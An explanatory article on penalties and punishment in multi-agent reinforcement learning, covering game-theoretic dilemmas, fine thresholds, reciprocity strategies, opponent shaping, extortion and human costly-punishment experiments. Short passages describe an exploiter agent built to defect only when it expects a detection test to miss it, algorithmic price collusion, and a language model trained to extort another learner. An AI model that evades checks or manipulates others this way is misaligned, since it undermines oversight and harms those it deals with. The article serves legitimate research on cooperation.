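# Penalising defection in learning agents: punishment, reward shaping and mechanism design

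## Why learning agents defect, and how a penalty changes the game

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Often several agents share one environment, as self-driving cars share a road or pricing programs share a market. If each agent learns to maximise only its own reward, the group can end up with far less than it could have had, because the agents learn to defect. An agent defects when it takes an action that benefits itself but harms the group by more than the agent gains.

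One family of remedies reduces the reward for defecting. A penalty, or fine, subtracts an amount from an agent's reward because of what the agent did. That amount may vanish or go to another agent. Economists and lawyers have long studied fines, but a learning agent responds to a fine only through the rewards it experiences in training, so the effect of a fine depends on how the agent learns as well as on the size of the fine.

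### The prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt

The simplest model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell of the table, the first number is the payoff to the agent choosing the row, and the second is the payoff to the agent choosing the column.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
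| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) and *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) both use these payoffs, which are standard in the field. An agent that switches from cooperating to defecting gains 1 whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), and the other agent loses 3. Social welfare, the sum of all agents' rewards, drops from 6 when both cooperate to 4 when one defects and 2 when both do.

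A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Both agents would get a higher payoff in the top left cell, but neither can get there alone.

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, quantify two motives for defection. Greed is the extra reward from exploiting a cooperator, and fear is the loss an agent avoids by defecting against a defector. Both equal 1 in the prisoner's dilemma here (4 minus 3 for greed, 1 minus 0 for fear). With the payoffs from Leibo and colleagues, two other classic games each have only one of these motives.

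| Game | Both cooperate | Defect on a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Both defect | Greed | Fear | Equilibria (without randomising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | both defect |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | one defects, one cooperates |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | both cooperate, or both defect |

In Chicken, an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator but does better to cooperate if the other agent defects. In Stag Hunt, an agent gains nothing by exploiting a cooperator, and its only reason to defect is the risk that its partner will defect.

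All three are social dilemmas, games in which all do better if all cooperate, but each agent has some reason to defect. Leibo and colleagues apply a formal test with four conditions. Mutual cooperation must beat mutual defection, being exploited, and an even chance of exploiting or being exploited (3 against an average of 2 in the prisoner's dilemma). The fourth condition is that greed, fear or both must be above zero.

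### Public goods and sequential dilemmas

With more than two agents, the usual model is the public goods game. In the version that Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, use, each of N agents invests an amount between 0 and 1 in a common pot, the pot grows by 20 per cent, and all agents share it equally. An agent's reward is its share of the pot minus its own investment:

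reward = (1.2 / N) × (sum of all investments) − own investment

Suppose four agents play a game in which each unit invested returns 0.3 to every agent. If all four invest 1, each earns 0.2. If only one withholds its investment, it earns 0.9 and the other three lose 0.1 each. A selfish agent invests nothing because it gets back only 0.3 of each unit it invests, and if all four reason that way, they all earn zero.

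These games treat cooperation as a single choice. Leibo and colleagues objected that real dilemmas stretch over time, and that "cooperate" and "defect" properly describe a policy, meaning the rule an agent uses to act on what it observes. They proposed the sequential social dilemma, a game played over many steps in a simulated world. To test whether a world qualifies, a researcher collects some policies that count as cooperative and some that count as defecting, plays them against each other, and writes the average long-run rewards into a two-by-two table. If the table passes the four-part test above, the world is a sequential social dilemma. Cooperativeness usually comes in degrees, so the researcher has to use some judgement in picking a measure of behaviour and setting cut-offs for the two labels.

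*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known example, Cleanup. Five agents move about a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. The apples grow in a field, and waste keeps building up in a separate body of water. The more waste there is, the slower the apples grow, and they stop growing once it covers 40 per cent of the water. Each episode begins just past that point, so there are no apples to eat until an agent clears some of the waste. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent can't collect apples while it is at the water.

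To confirm that Cleanup is a dilemma, Hughes and colleagues removed the ability to clean from some agents, gave the rest a small share in the group's reward, and trained groups with different mixtures of the two. When enough others cleaned, a free-rider earned more than a cleaner. The motive for defecting in Cleanup is thus greed, as *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) also reports, whereas in a sequential version of Stag Hunt it is fear. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reports the same pattern of rewards among human players.

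Cleanup is a public goods dilemma, because agents cooperate by giving up some of their own reward to supply something for everyone. Hughes and colleagues paired it with Harvest, a commons dilemma in which agents cooperate by holding back from picking apples, which grow back faster where more apples remain.

### How an independent learner updates its behaviour

An independent learner adjusts its behaviour based on its own observations and rewards, and treats every other agent as part of the environment. Most belong to one of two families.

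In value learning, the agent keeps an estimate of how much reward each action leads to. Q-learning, the most common form, works as follows. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability, the exploration rate, it picks at random. It then sees the reward and moves the estimate for the action it took part of the way towards what it has just learned:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward + discount × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

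The discount is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an agent ignores the future, has a learning rate of 0.1 and currently values defection at 2. It defects against a cooperator, receives 4, and raises its estimate of defection's value to 2.2.

If the other agent cooperates in a fraction y of rounds, cooperating earns 3y on average and defecting earns 3y + 1. An agent that samples both actions against the same partner behaviour will therefore settle on an estimate for defection that is 1 above its estimate for cooperation, whatever y is, and so it defects. The other agent learns in the same way and defects too. With an exploration rate of 0.1, each still cooperates by accident in 5 per cent of rounds, so cooperation earns about 0.15 and defection about 1.15. Both agents now earn much less than they did at the start, but they still have good evidence that defecting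 is the better action.

Policy-gradient learning skips the estimates of actions, or uses them only as an aid, and adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly. After each action the agent makes that action more likely if things went better than expected and less likely if they went worse, in proportion to the difference. Let x be the agent's own probability of cooperating and y the other's. With the standard payoffs, the agent's expected reward works out to

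1 − x + 3y

The agent controls only x, and each increase in x lowers its reward by the same amount, so it cooperates less and less as it follows the slope of its own reward. The other agent controls the larger term, 3y. Social welfare is 2 + 2x + 2y, which rises with both x and y, so each agent learns in the direction that lowers social welfare.

Experiments support the arithmetic. Baumann and colleagues trained pairs of policy-gradient learners that each started with a 25 per cent chance of cooperating. After 4,000 episodes of the prisoner's dilemma, the probability of mutual cooperation was 0.004 per cent and social welfare was 2.024, almost the minimum. Anastassacos and colleagues report that two Q-learners with the standard payoffs learn to defect every time.

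Policy-gradient learners tend to defect even when the game is repeated, although repetition makes cooperative equilibria possible. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) let agents condition their choice on the previous round and gave them the exact gradient of their long-run reward, with no sampling noise. From random starting points, the agents still learned to defect with high probability. Foerster and colleagues attribute this to each agent treating the other as a fixed part of the environment, and so ignoring how its own behaviour changes what the other will learn.

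For other two-agent games, the slope of an agent's reward with respect to its own cooperation is −(y × greed + (1 − y) × fear), where y is its partner's probability of cooperating. In Stag Hunt, with greed of −1 and fear of 1, the slope is 2y − 1, so an agent learns to cooperate if its partner cooperates more than half the time, and learns to defect otherwise. Baumann and colleagues started both agents at 25 per cent cooperation, below this threshold, which explains why they found the same 0.004 per cent in Stag Hunt even though mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and a better one for both agents.

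Value learners are less predictable. The argument above assumed that an agent's two estimates refer to the same partner behaviour, but in practice the estimate for a rarely tried action goes stale. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) show how this can produce cycles in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. Suppose two Q-learners with no memory of past rounds are cooperating. One discovers that defection pays, the other soon follows, and the value that both place on defection falls quickly. Neither has tried cooperation much in the meantime, so both still value it at roughly what it earned when they cooperated together, and they return to it. The cycle then repeats, though neither agent is retaliating against the other. The game is a two-player public goods game, and one setting of it is the standard prisoner's dilemma on a different scale. For that setting, their formula for an idealised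 pair with identical starting estimates implies that such partial cooperation can persist whenever the exploration rate is below about 0.42. The agents can also settle on defection, depending on where they start.

Memory can also lead learners to cooperate. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that a Q-learner that remembers the last round and trains against a copy of itself can move from constant defection to a cooperative strategy if its initial estimates are high enough. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, studied learners that never stop exploring and so never settle permanently. They derived a boundary that predicts fairly accurately which payoffs and learning settings lead such agents to cooperate most of the time. But defection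 prevails when the players ignore experience or discount the future heavily, according to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026). Mutual defection is therefore common among value learners but far from certain.

Plain independent learners have done poorly in larger worlds. Those that Hughes and colleagues trained did not reach good outcomes in either Cleanup or Harvest, and *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) still takes that failure as its starting point. These worlds add a difficulty that the two-by-two games lack. The sacrifice in cleaning is immediate, while the benefit arrives later and mostly goes to others, so an agent has trouble connecting the two even where cleaning would leave it better off. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), language-model agents in a variant of Cleanup also free-rode, and did so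 more and more over successive trials.

### How large a fine must be

Now suppose that each agent loses an amount f every time it defects. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 4 − f and cooperating earns 3. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 − f and cooperating earns 0. If f is greater than 1, an agent does better to cooperate whatever the other does, and mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium.

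The same threshold applies to learning. A fine of f changes the slope of a policy-gradient learner's reward from −1 to f − 1, so a fine above 1 reverses the direction of learning. In general, a fine that is always imposed must exceed both greed and fear, because it subtracts f from each, and the game stops being a social dilemma once both are below zero. In the four-agent public goods game, the fine must exceed 0.7 per unit withheld, because an agent gives up 1 for each unit it invests and gets back 0.3.

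The threshold is the same whether the fine vanishes or goes to the other agent, because the defector loses f either way. Christoffersen and colleagues work through an example in which the defector pays a fine of 1.5 to the other agent, in a prisoner's dilemma with the same greed and fear as the standard one. With the standard payoffs, the same fine gives the following.

| Outcome | No fine | Fine of 1.5, destroyed | Fine of 1.5, paid to the other agent |
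|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| One defects (defector first) | 4, 0 | 2.5, 0 | 2.5, 1.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 1 |

Where the fine goes matters a great deal when it is too small to deter defection. If a fine of 0.8 is destroyed, defection is still the better choice by 0.2, so the agents keep defecting and each earns 0.2 instead of 1. If each agent paid the 0.8 to the other, the payments would cancel out and both would still earn 1. A fine large enough to deter defection takes almost nothing from the agents once they have learned, because they then defect only when they explore.

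A smaller or temporary fine is sometimes enough. In Stag Hunt, agents that start with a 25 per cent chance of cooperating face a slope of −0.5, so any fine above 0.5 moves them towards cooperation. Once both cooperate more than half the time, the fine can be removed, because the game's own payoffs then lead them to full cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs always favour defection, so the fine has to remain.

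### What every method has to settle

The threshold of 1 assumes that someone notices each defection, knows the payoffs, and collects the right amount from the right agent at no expense. Any practical method must specify who detects defection, who sets the fine, who bears the expense of enforcing it, and what stops its misuse.

Defection is easy to detect when agents choose between two labelled actions. In Cleanup, an agent standing among the apples may be free-riding or may have just come back from cleaning the water, and observing a single step isn't enough to tell which. If some defections go undetected, the fine generally has to be larger than it would be if every defection were caught. The right amount is also harder to set in Cleanup, because the gain from free-riding depends on what everyone else is doing, and a fine that is too small does harm if the fined reward is destroyed.

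Punishment reduces the defector's reward, but it may reduce the punisher's too. The Cleanup agents that Hughes and colleagues built have a fining beam that takes 50 from its target's reward and 1 from that of the agent firing it. Each agent would then prefer that another fire the beam. This problem is known as second-order free riding, in which agents benefit from the cooperation that punishment sustains but leave the punishing to others. Agents can also fine one that has spent the whole episode cleaning, and the beam works just as well on it. If fines go to whoever imposes them, agents have a reason to fine the innocent.

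The main methods differ in who does these jobs. An agent can punish a defector by refusing to cooperate in later rounds, or by giving up some of its own reward to reduce the defector's. A designer can write the penalty into the agent's own reward before training. An outside planner can watch the agents and learn which rewards and penalties to give them. The agents can also agree in advance to contracts under which a defector transfers some of its reward to the others.

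## Punishing by withdrawing cooperation in later rounds

When agents meet repeatedly, one can punish another's defection by refusing to cooperate in later rounds. The punisher must remember what its partner did, but it doesn't need a fine, an outside enforcer or a special action. The punisher usually loses something too, because mutual defection gives each agent a payoff of 1 per round instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

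### Grim trigger, tit-for-tat and the folk theorem

The harshest strategy of this kind is grim trigger. An agent using it cooperates until someone defects, and then defects forever. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, and after every round there is a chance d that they play another. Against grim trigger, an agent that always cooperates expects a total of

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3 / (1 − d)

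An agent that defects straight away gets 4, and then 1 in each later round:

4 + d + d² + … = 4 + d / (1 − d)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when d is 1/3 or more. A defector gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round, so defecting is better only if the expected number of later rounds is less than 1/2. If the game never ends but an agent discounts later rewards, its discount factor replaces d.

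The agents must not know which round is the last. If they do, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Tit-for-tat is milder. An agent using it cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, although it can never outscore its partner in a match. With the standard payoffs, a partner does no better by always defecting, or by alternating between defection and cooperation, than by always cooperating if d is at least 1/3, the same threshold as for grim trigger.

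Conditional threats can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. According to a family of results known as the folk theorem, if another round is likely enough, agents can sustain as an equilibrium any average outcome that the game allows and that gives each agent more than it could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can always secure 1 by defecting. Suppose one agent defects in three rounds out of five while the other always cooperates, and each threatens to defect forever if the other departs from this pattern. The first agent averages 3.6 and the second 1.2. This is an equilibrium because even the second agent does better than the 1 per round it would get after departing. Constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

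In a larger group, the threat is also hard to direct at the defector alone. In the public goods game with four agents, where each unit invested returns 0.3 to everyone, an agent that stops investing to punish a free-rider takes 0.3 from each of the other three agents, two of which did nothing wrong. If all four use grim trigger, a free-rider gains 0.7 once and then loses 0.2 in every later round, so cooperation holds only if d is at least 7/9, or about 0.78.

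### Mistakes and forgiveness

Learning agents explore, so they sometimes defect by accident. The table shows what two agents with the same strategy do after the first agent defects by mistake. C stands for cooperate and D for defect.

| Strategy of both agents | Mistake | Next round | Then | Then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| Tit-for-tat | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
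| Pavlov | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

If both agents play grim trigger, one accidental defection permanently reduces their payoffs to 1 each per round. After the same mistake, two tit-for-tat players alternate in retaliating and average 2 each per round. A second mistake may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. If mistakes keep happening, however rarely, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four possible outcomes, and each player's long-run average stays at 2.

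After the mistake, the injured tit-for-tat player would do better not to retaliate, because it would get 3 in every round instead of alternating between 4 and 0. An agent would therefore rather not carry out the threat behind tit-for-tat. Bertrand and colleagues note that grim trigger, Pavlov and constant defection don't have this weakness, since each remains a best response to itself after any history of play, provided players value future payoffs enough.

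One repair is generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and also forgives a random fraction g of defections by cooperating after them. If another round is nearly certain, a partner that defects once gains 1, then loses 3 with probability 1 − g when it goes back to cooperating. Retaliation therefore still deters defection as long as g is below 2/3. If g is 1/3, a run of retaliation lasts two rounds on average.

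Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift, recovers from mistakes without randomising. It cooperates if both agents made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. The punishment lasts one round and lowers the defector's payoff by 2, so it deters a gain of 1 only if d is above 1/2. Pavlov also does badly against an agent that always defects, because it cooperates every second round.

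### Why independent learners rarely find reciprocity

Let p be the probability that an agent cooperates after its partner has cooperated, and q the probability that it cooperates after its partner has defected. Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0. If another round is nearly certain, a partner that cooperates gives up 1 now and gains 3 × (p − q) in the next round. The slope of its reward with respect to its own cooperation is

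3 × (p − q) − 1

The partner therefore learns to cooperate only if p exceeds q by more than 1/3. Untrained agents choose more or less at random, whatever happened before, so p and q start out nearly equal and both agents learn to defect. An independent learner's update doesn't create this gap either. While its partner's choices don't yet depend on its own, cooperating lowers its payoff by 1, so it learns to reduce both p and q.

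Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, tested this under conditions that favoured cooperation. Their policy-gradient learners remembered the last round, began as if both had just cooperated, and faced only a 5 per cent chance of the game ending after each round. They could have learned tit-for-tat, grim trigger or Pavlov. But they reliably learned lasting cooperation only when the payoffs also made it the better choice in a single round, so that the game was no longer a dilemma.

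Lerer and Peysakhovich contrast this with evolution, where reciprocity does spread. A few tit-for-tat players in a population of defectors lose a little in the first round against each defector but gain a lot when they meet each other. A learner with only one partner misses this gain because it has no second reciprocator to meet.

The self-play Q-learners of Bertrand and colleagues are an exception. Because their initial Q-values are high, they try cooperating after mutual defection and then keep cooperating, which is the Pavlov strategy. Pricing algorithms that learn to punish price cuts rely on the same kind of conditional threat.

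### Building the switch by hand

In early landmark work, Lerer and Peysakhovich built a reciprocating agent instead of relying on learning to produce one. In a world of many steps, no single action counts as "defect", so an agent has no simple move to copy. Their method instead measures how much the partner has gained.

1. Before deployment, train two pairs of policies in simulation. In one pair each agent maximises its own reward, which produces a defecting policy. In the other each agent receives the sum of both rewards, which produces a cooperative policy.
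2. Start by playing the cooperative policy. Whenever the partner acts differently from what that policy would have done, simulate many copies of the game. Half begin with the partner's actual action and half with the cooperative one, and both agents cooperate from then on. The difference in the partner's average reward is its debit for that step.
3. Add up the debits. Once the total passes a threshold, use more simulations to find how many steps of the defecting policy would cost the partner more than its gain multiplied by a safety factor greater than 1.
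4. Play the defecting policy for that many steps, clear the total and return to cooperation.

In the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, a single defection creates a debit of 1 and each round of mutual defection lowers the partner's payoff by 2, so one round of punishment is enough for any safety factor below 2. The partner doesn't have to make amends before cooperation resumes, as it would with tit-for-tat. A higher threshold tolerates more error in the simulations but lets more defection go unpunished. A larger safety factor deters defection more strongly but makes false alarms more harmful.

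The main test was Coins, also called the Coin Game. Two agents move about a five-by-five grid where coins appear in two colours, one for each agent. An agent earns 1 for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Each cell below gives the average total reward of the agent named on the left.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner uses the switching method |
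|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| Always defect | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| Switching method | 69 | −14 | 63 |

An agent scores 109 by exploiting an unconditional cooperator and 68 by cooperating with it. Against the switching agent, cooperating is the better choice, scoring 65 compared with 32 for defecting. Because the switching agent tries cooperating again after a defection, it loses 14 against a constant defector, whereas a defector in its place would have gained 2.

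Measuring value instead of actions turned out to be essential for detecting defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich also built a grim trigger agent that treats any departure from its own cooperative policy as defection. Two such agents earned 2 each, no better than defectors, because there are often several equally good routes to a coin and each agent mistook the other's route for defection.

They then trained a new selfish agent from scratch against fixed partners. It learned to grab every coin when its partner always cooperated or always defected, and learned to cooperate when its partner used the switching method. This is good evidence that a well-calibrated threat can lead an ordinary learner to cooperate, though the test used a small world with two symmetrical agents. The method also assumes that the agent can simulate the game and knows its partner's rewards.

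### Opponent shaping

An agent can also learn to reciprocate if its update takes account of how its partner learns. This is opponent shaping, and it began with the method of Foerster and colleagues, learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA. An independent learner improves its reward against the partner's current policy. A LOLA agent improves the reward it would get after its partner's next update:

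V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = step size × slope of V₂ with respect to θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' policies, V₁ and V₂ are their expected long-run rewards, and Δθ₂ is the step that an independent learner would take in the partner's place. The agent's update has an extra term, which is the effect of the partner's policy on the agent's reward multiplied by the effect of the agent's policy on the gradient of V₂ with respect to θ₂.

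In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, this term is zero, because the partner loses 1 by cooperating whatever the agent does. In the repeated game, the partner's slope is 3 × (p − q) − 1, which rises with p and falls with q. The agent benefits when its partner cooperates more, so the term raises p and lowers q, which moves the agent towards tit-for-tat entirely out of self-interest.

Foerster and colleagues ran 50 pairs of agents in a repeated game where mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 a round and mutual defection gives each −2. They classed 81 per cent of LOLA agents as playing tit-for-tat, compared with 20.8 per cent of independent learners. The average reward was −1.06 for LOLA agents and −1.98 for independent learners. In the Coin Game, about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. The share fell to about 60 per cent when they had to infer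 their partner's policy from its behaviour instead of reading its parameters.

LOLA assumes that its partner is an independent learner, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes some failures to this assumption, which leads each agent to push ahead, expecting the other to give way. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape its partner without being shaped in return.

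Later methods drop the explicit prediction of the partner's next step. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced shaping to a change in how strongly each action is reinforced. To an action's advantage, the amount by which it turned out better than expected, their method adds a term:

own advantage + β × partner's advantage × (discounted sum of own earlier advantages)

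The constant β sets the strength of the effect. The sum is positive if the interaction has gone well for the agent so far, and the agent then learns to favour actions that help its partner. If the sum is negative, the agent learns to favour actions that hurt its partner, so the formula is close to tit-for-tat written as a learning rule.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used Advantage Alignment to train language models in three two-player dilemmas. The trained agents cooperated with each other, and one that had stopped learning held up against a selfish learner trained to play against it. The method uses both agents' advantages, so whoever runs the training needs access to both agents' rewards. It is also unclear how easily the original Advantage Alignment results can be reproduced. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in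 *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, tried to reproduce earlier methods before entering them in a tournament, and excluded Advantage Alignment because it failed this test.

### Learning equilibria

A method that cooperates with copies of itself may still be a poor choice for whoever deploys it if a rival could do better by deploying something else. Clifton and Riché focus on this problem in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 working draft from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems. They treat the choice of learning algorithm as a game. Each agent's owner submits an algorithm, and the owner's payoff is the average reward that the algorithm collects. A learning equilibrium is a set of algorithms from which no owner gains by switching to another.

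Clifton and Riché's construction requires the owners to agree beforehand on a measure of welfare, such as the sum of rewards, to determine which of the folk theorem's many equilibria to aim for. Time is divided into blocks. If the partner kept to the agreed learning procedure throughout the last block, the agent spends the next one learning and then playing the policy that maximises welfare. If not, the agent spends the next block learning and playing a punishment policy, and then disregards the partner's past deviations. Clifton and Riché prove that this is a learning equilibrium if each agent can check the other's updates and the environment never locks the agents into an irreversible state. They regard the second condition as unrealistic.

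They wanted punishments just severe enough to deter defection, so they chose blocks of limited length over grim trigger. Within each block, though, the punishment is harsh, because their agents train the punishment policy to make the partner's reward as low as possible.

In experiments, the agents could see only each other's actions, so they used a statistical test to judge whether those actions fitted a cooperative learner. Pairs of these agents reached full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. When one of them punished an independent learner in the Coin Game, the learner did worse than it would have against a copy of itself, but it didn't start cooperating, and the punisher's own rewards were very low. A threat changes behaviour only if the other learner responds to it during training, or if that learner's owner anticipates the threat and picks a different algorithm.

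Agents may try to evade a test for defection. In a later version, *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché built an exploiter that simulates the test and defects only when it expects to go undetected. Even with an accurate copy of the test, the exploiter ended up cooperating, apparently because it came to predict that its defections would be detected.

### Extortion

Threats to withdraw cooperation can enforce an uneven split of rewards as well as the even one discussed so far. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that an agent that remembers only one round can enforce a linear relation between its own long-run reward and its partner's, whatever the partner does. With an extortion strategy, the agent's surplus over the mutual-defection payoff is a fixed multiple of its partner's surplus.

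With the standard payoffs, one such strategy is to cooperate 60 per cent of the time after the partner cooperates and never after it defects (p = 0.6 and q = 0). If the partner cooperates in a fraction y of rounds, by any pattern at all, the extortioner cooperates in 0.6y of them. Their average rewards are then

extortioner: 1 − 0.6y + 3y = 1 + 2.4y

partner: 1 − y + 3 × 0.6y = 1 + 0.8y

The extortioner's surplus is three times its partner's. A partner that improves its reward step by step will raise y to 1, since each increase earns it more, and the pair settles at 3.4 and 1.8, whereas tit-for-tat would have given them 3 each. The partner earns more by cooperating whenever the gap between p and q is above 1/3, so an extortioner can use a smaller gap than tit-for-tat and earn more for itself. With p = 0.4 the split is 3.6 to 1.2, the same as in the folk theorem example.

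A fixed strategy of this kind can't raise its own average payoff above about 3.67 a round, because beyond that the partner does better by defecting. An agent that keeps changing its behaviour while its partner learns can earn more. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model to shape the learning of another, which updated itself after every 20 rounds. The shaper averaged 3.96 a round and its partner 0.10, whereas two ordinary learners got 1 each. The partner could have had at least 1 by always defecting, but its updates never led it to do so. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the partner cooperating, and finally let it decline. In Stag Hunt, where the shaper's interests coincide with its partner's, the same method raised both agents' payoffs from 1.30 to 3.96.

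Extortion works only if the partner gives in. In the example above, a partner that refuses and keeps defecting loses 0.8 a round, while the extortioner loses 2.4. An extortioner that can adapt therefore has the stronger reason to back down.

When two extortioners meet, each cooperates only 60 per cent as often as the other, so cooperation dies out and both earn 1. This limits how far extortion can spread by evolution. Suppose a population contains extortioners and unconditional cooperators who meet at random, and the more successful strategy grows. Extortion spreads when it is rare, because an extortioner earns 3.4 from a cooperator, while two cooperators earn 3 each. As extortioners become more common, they meet each other more often and earn only 1, whereas a cooperator who meets an extortioner earns 1.8. Extortion stops spreading when extortioners make up a third of the population, because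 the two strategies then do equally well.

If both extortioners learn, they can end up cooperating rather than in a standoff. Each partly rewards the other for cooperating, so each gains by cooperating more. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) traced this process in stages in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They first trained an agent against many fixed strategies until it could work out its partner's strategy within a game and adapt to it. They then froze that agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other, and the two learned to cooperate.

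The same thing happened without the staging when agents played half their games against other learners and half against randomly drawn fixed strategies, and were not told which they faced. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, or told each agent whom it was playing, the agents went back to mutual defection. Varied partners force an agent to stay adaptable, which lets other agents influence it.

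Lee and colleagues found a learning rule whose agents exploit independent learners but cooperate with each other. They searched for a rule that maximises an agent's reward over its whole lifetime, against partners that included independent learners and copies of itself. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an independent learner paired with an agent using the rule ended up cooperating in 92.9 per cent of rounds, while the agent cooperated in only 16.4 per cent. When the agent instead played its final policy from the first match, the learner cooperated in just 14.1 per cent of rounds, so the pressure to cooperate came from how the policy changed over time and not from the final policy alone. Two agents using the rule cooperated in 99.8 per cent of the final rounds.

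Two older shaping methods, which had trained only against independent learners, did much worse against copies of themselves. In Chicken, neither yielded, and their scores in these matches were the lowest of any method. In the Coin Game, Lee and colleagues' search found only a rule that does no shaping and behaves like an ordinary policy-gradient learner.

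## Letting agents fine one another

A fine lets an agent punish one defector and keep cooperating with everyone else, which it can't do if it punishes by withdrawing cooperation. But imposing a fine usually reduces the punisher's own reward, so a self-interested agent needs a reason to punish.

### Costly punishment among people

The idea comes from experiments in which people played public goods games for money. Fehr and Gächter (1999) reported in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* that players punished free-riders heavily, even though punishing cost them money and brought no material benefit. The further a player fell short of the group's standard, the more the others punished them.

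The best-known experiment of this kind is *Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002). As Sigmund (2007) describes it, groups played six rounds without punishment and then six with it. Contributions fell in the first half and rose quickly to almost 100 per cent in the second. They rose even when players changed groups after every round and knew they would never meet again, so punishers could not benefit if a free-rider began to contribute. People will evidently pay to punish for reasons other than their own earnings, probably including anger at being exploited. A reinforcement learner has no such motive unless a designer builds one in.

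People also punish cooperators. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Players in groups of four received 20 tokens each per round, and every token contributed earned 0.4 tokens for each member of the group. After seeing what the others had contributed, a player could assign up to 10 deduction points to each of them. Each point cost the punisher one token and the target three. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and nobody learned who had punished them.

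The punishment of free-riders varied only modestly from city to city, but unjust punishment varied greatly. Herrmann and colleagues defined unjust punishment as punishing someone who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some cities players punished these people as harshly as they punished free-riders. Revenge seems to have been one motive, because players who had just been punished went on to punish more cooperators, who were the most likely to have punished them. Average contributions ranged from 29 per cent of the endowment in the least cooperative city to 90 per cent in the most cooperative, and they were lower where unjust punishment was more common. In some cities, the option to punish did not increase cooperation.

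### Second-order free riding

The same game shows why a purely self-interested player would hesitate to punish. Suppose three players each contribute all 20 of their tokens and the fourth contributes nothing. The fourth player gains 12 tokens by free riding, so a punisher must assign at least five points to make it unprofitable. The table gives each player's earnings for the round.

| | Free-rider | Punisher | Each other cooperator | Group total |
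|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute | 32 | 32 | 32 | 128 |
| One free-rides, nobody punishes | 44 | 24 | 24 | 116 |
| One free-rides, one player assigns five points | 29 | 19 | 24 | 96 |

If the free-rider contributes in the next round, each of the other three earns 8 tokens more than before. The punisher spent 5 tokens, so its net gain is 3, while the two players who did not punish gain 8 each. If all three wait for someone else to punish, the free-rider keeps free riding. If the players will never meet again, the punisher loses 5 tokens and gets nothing back.

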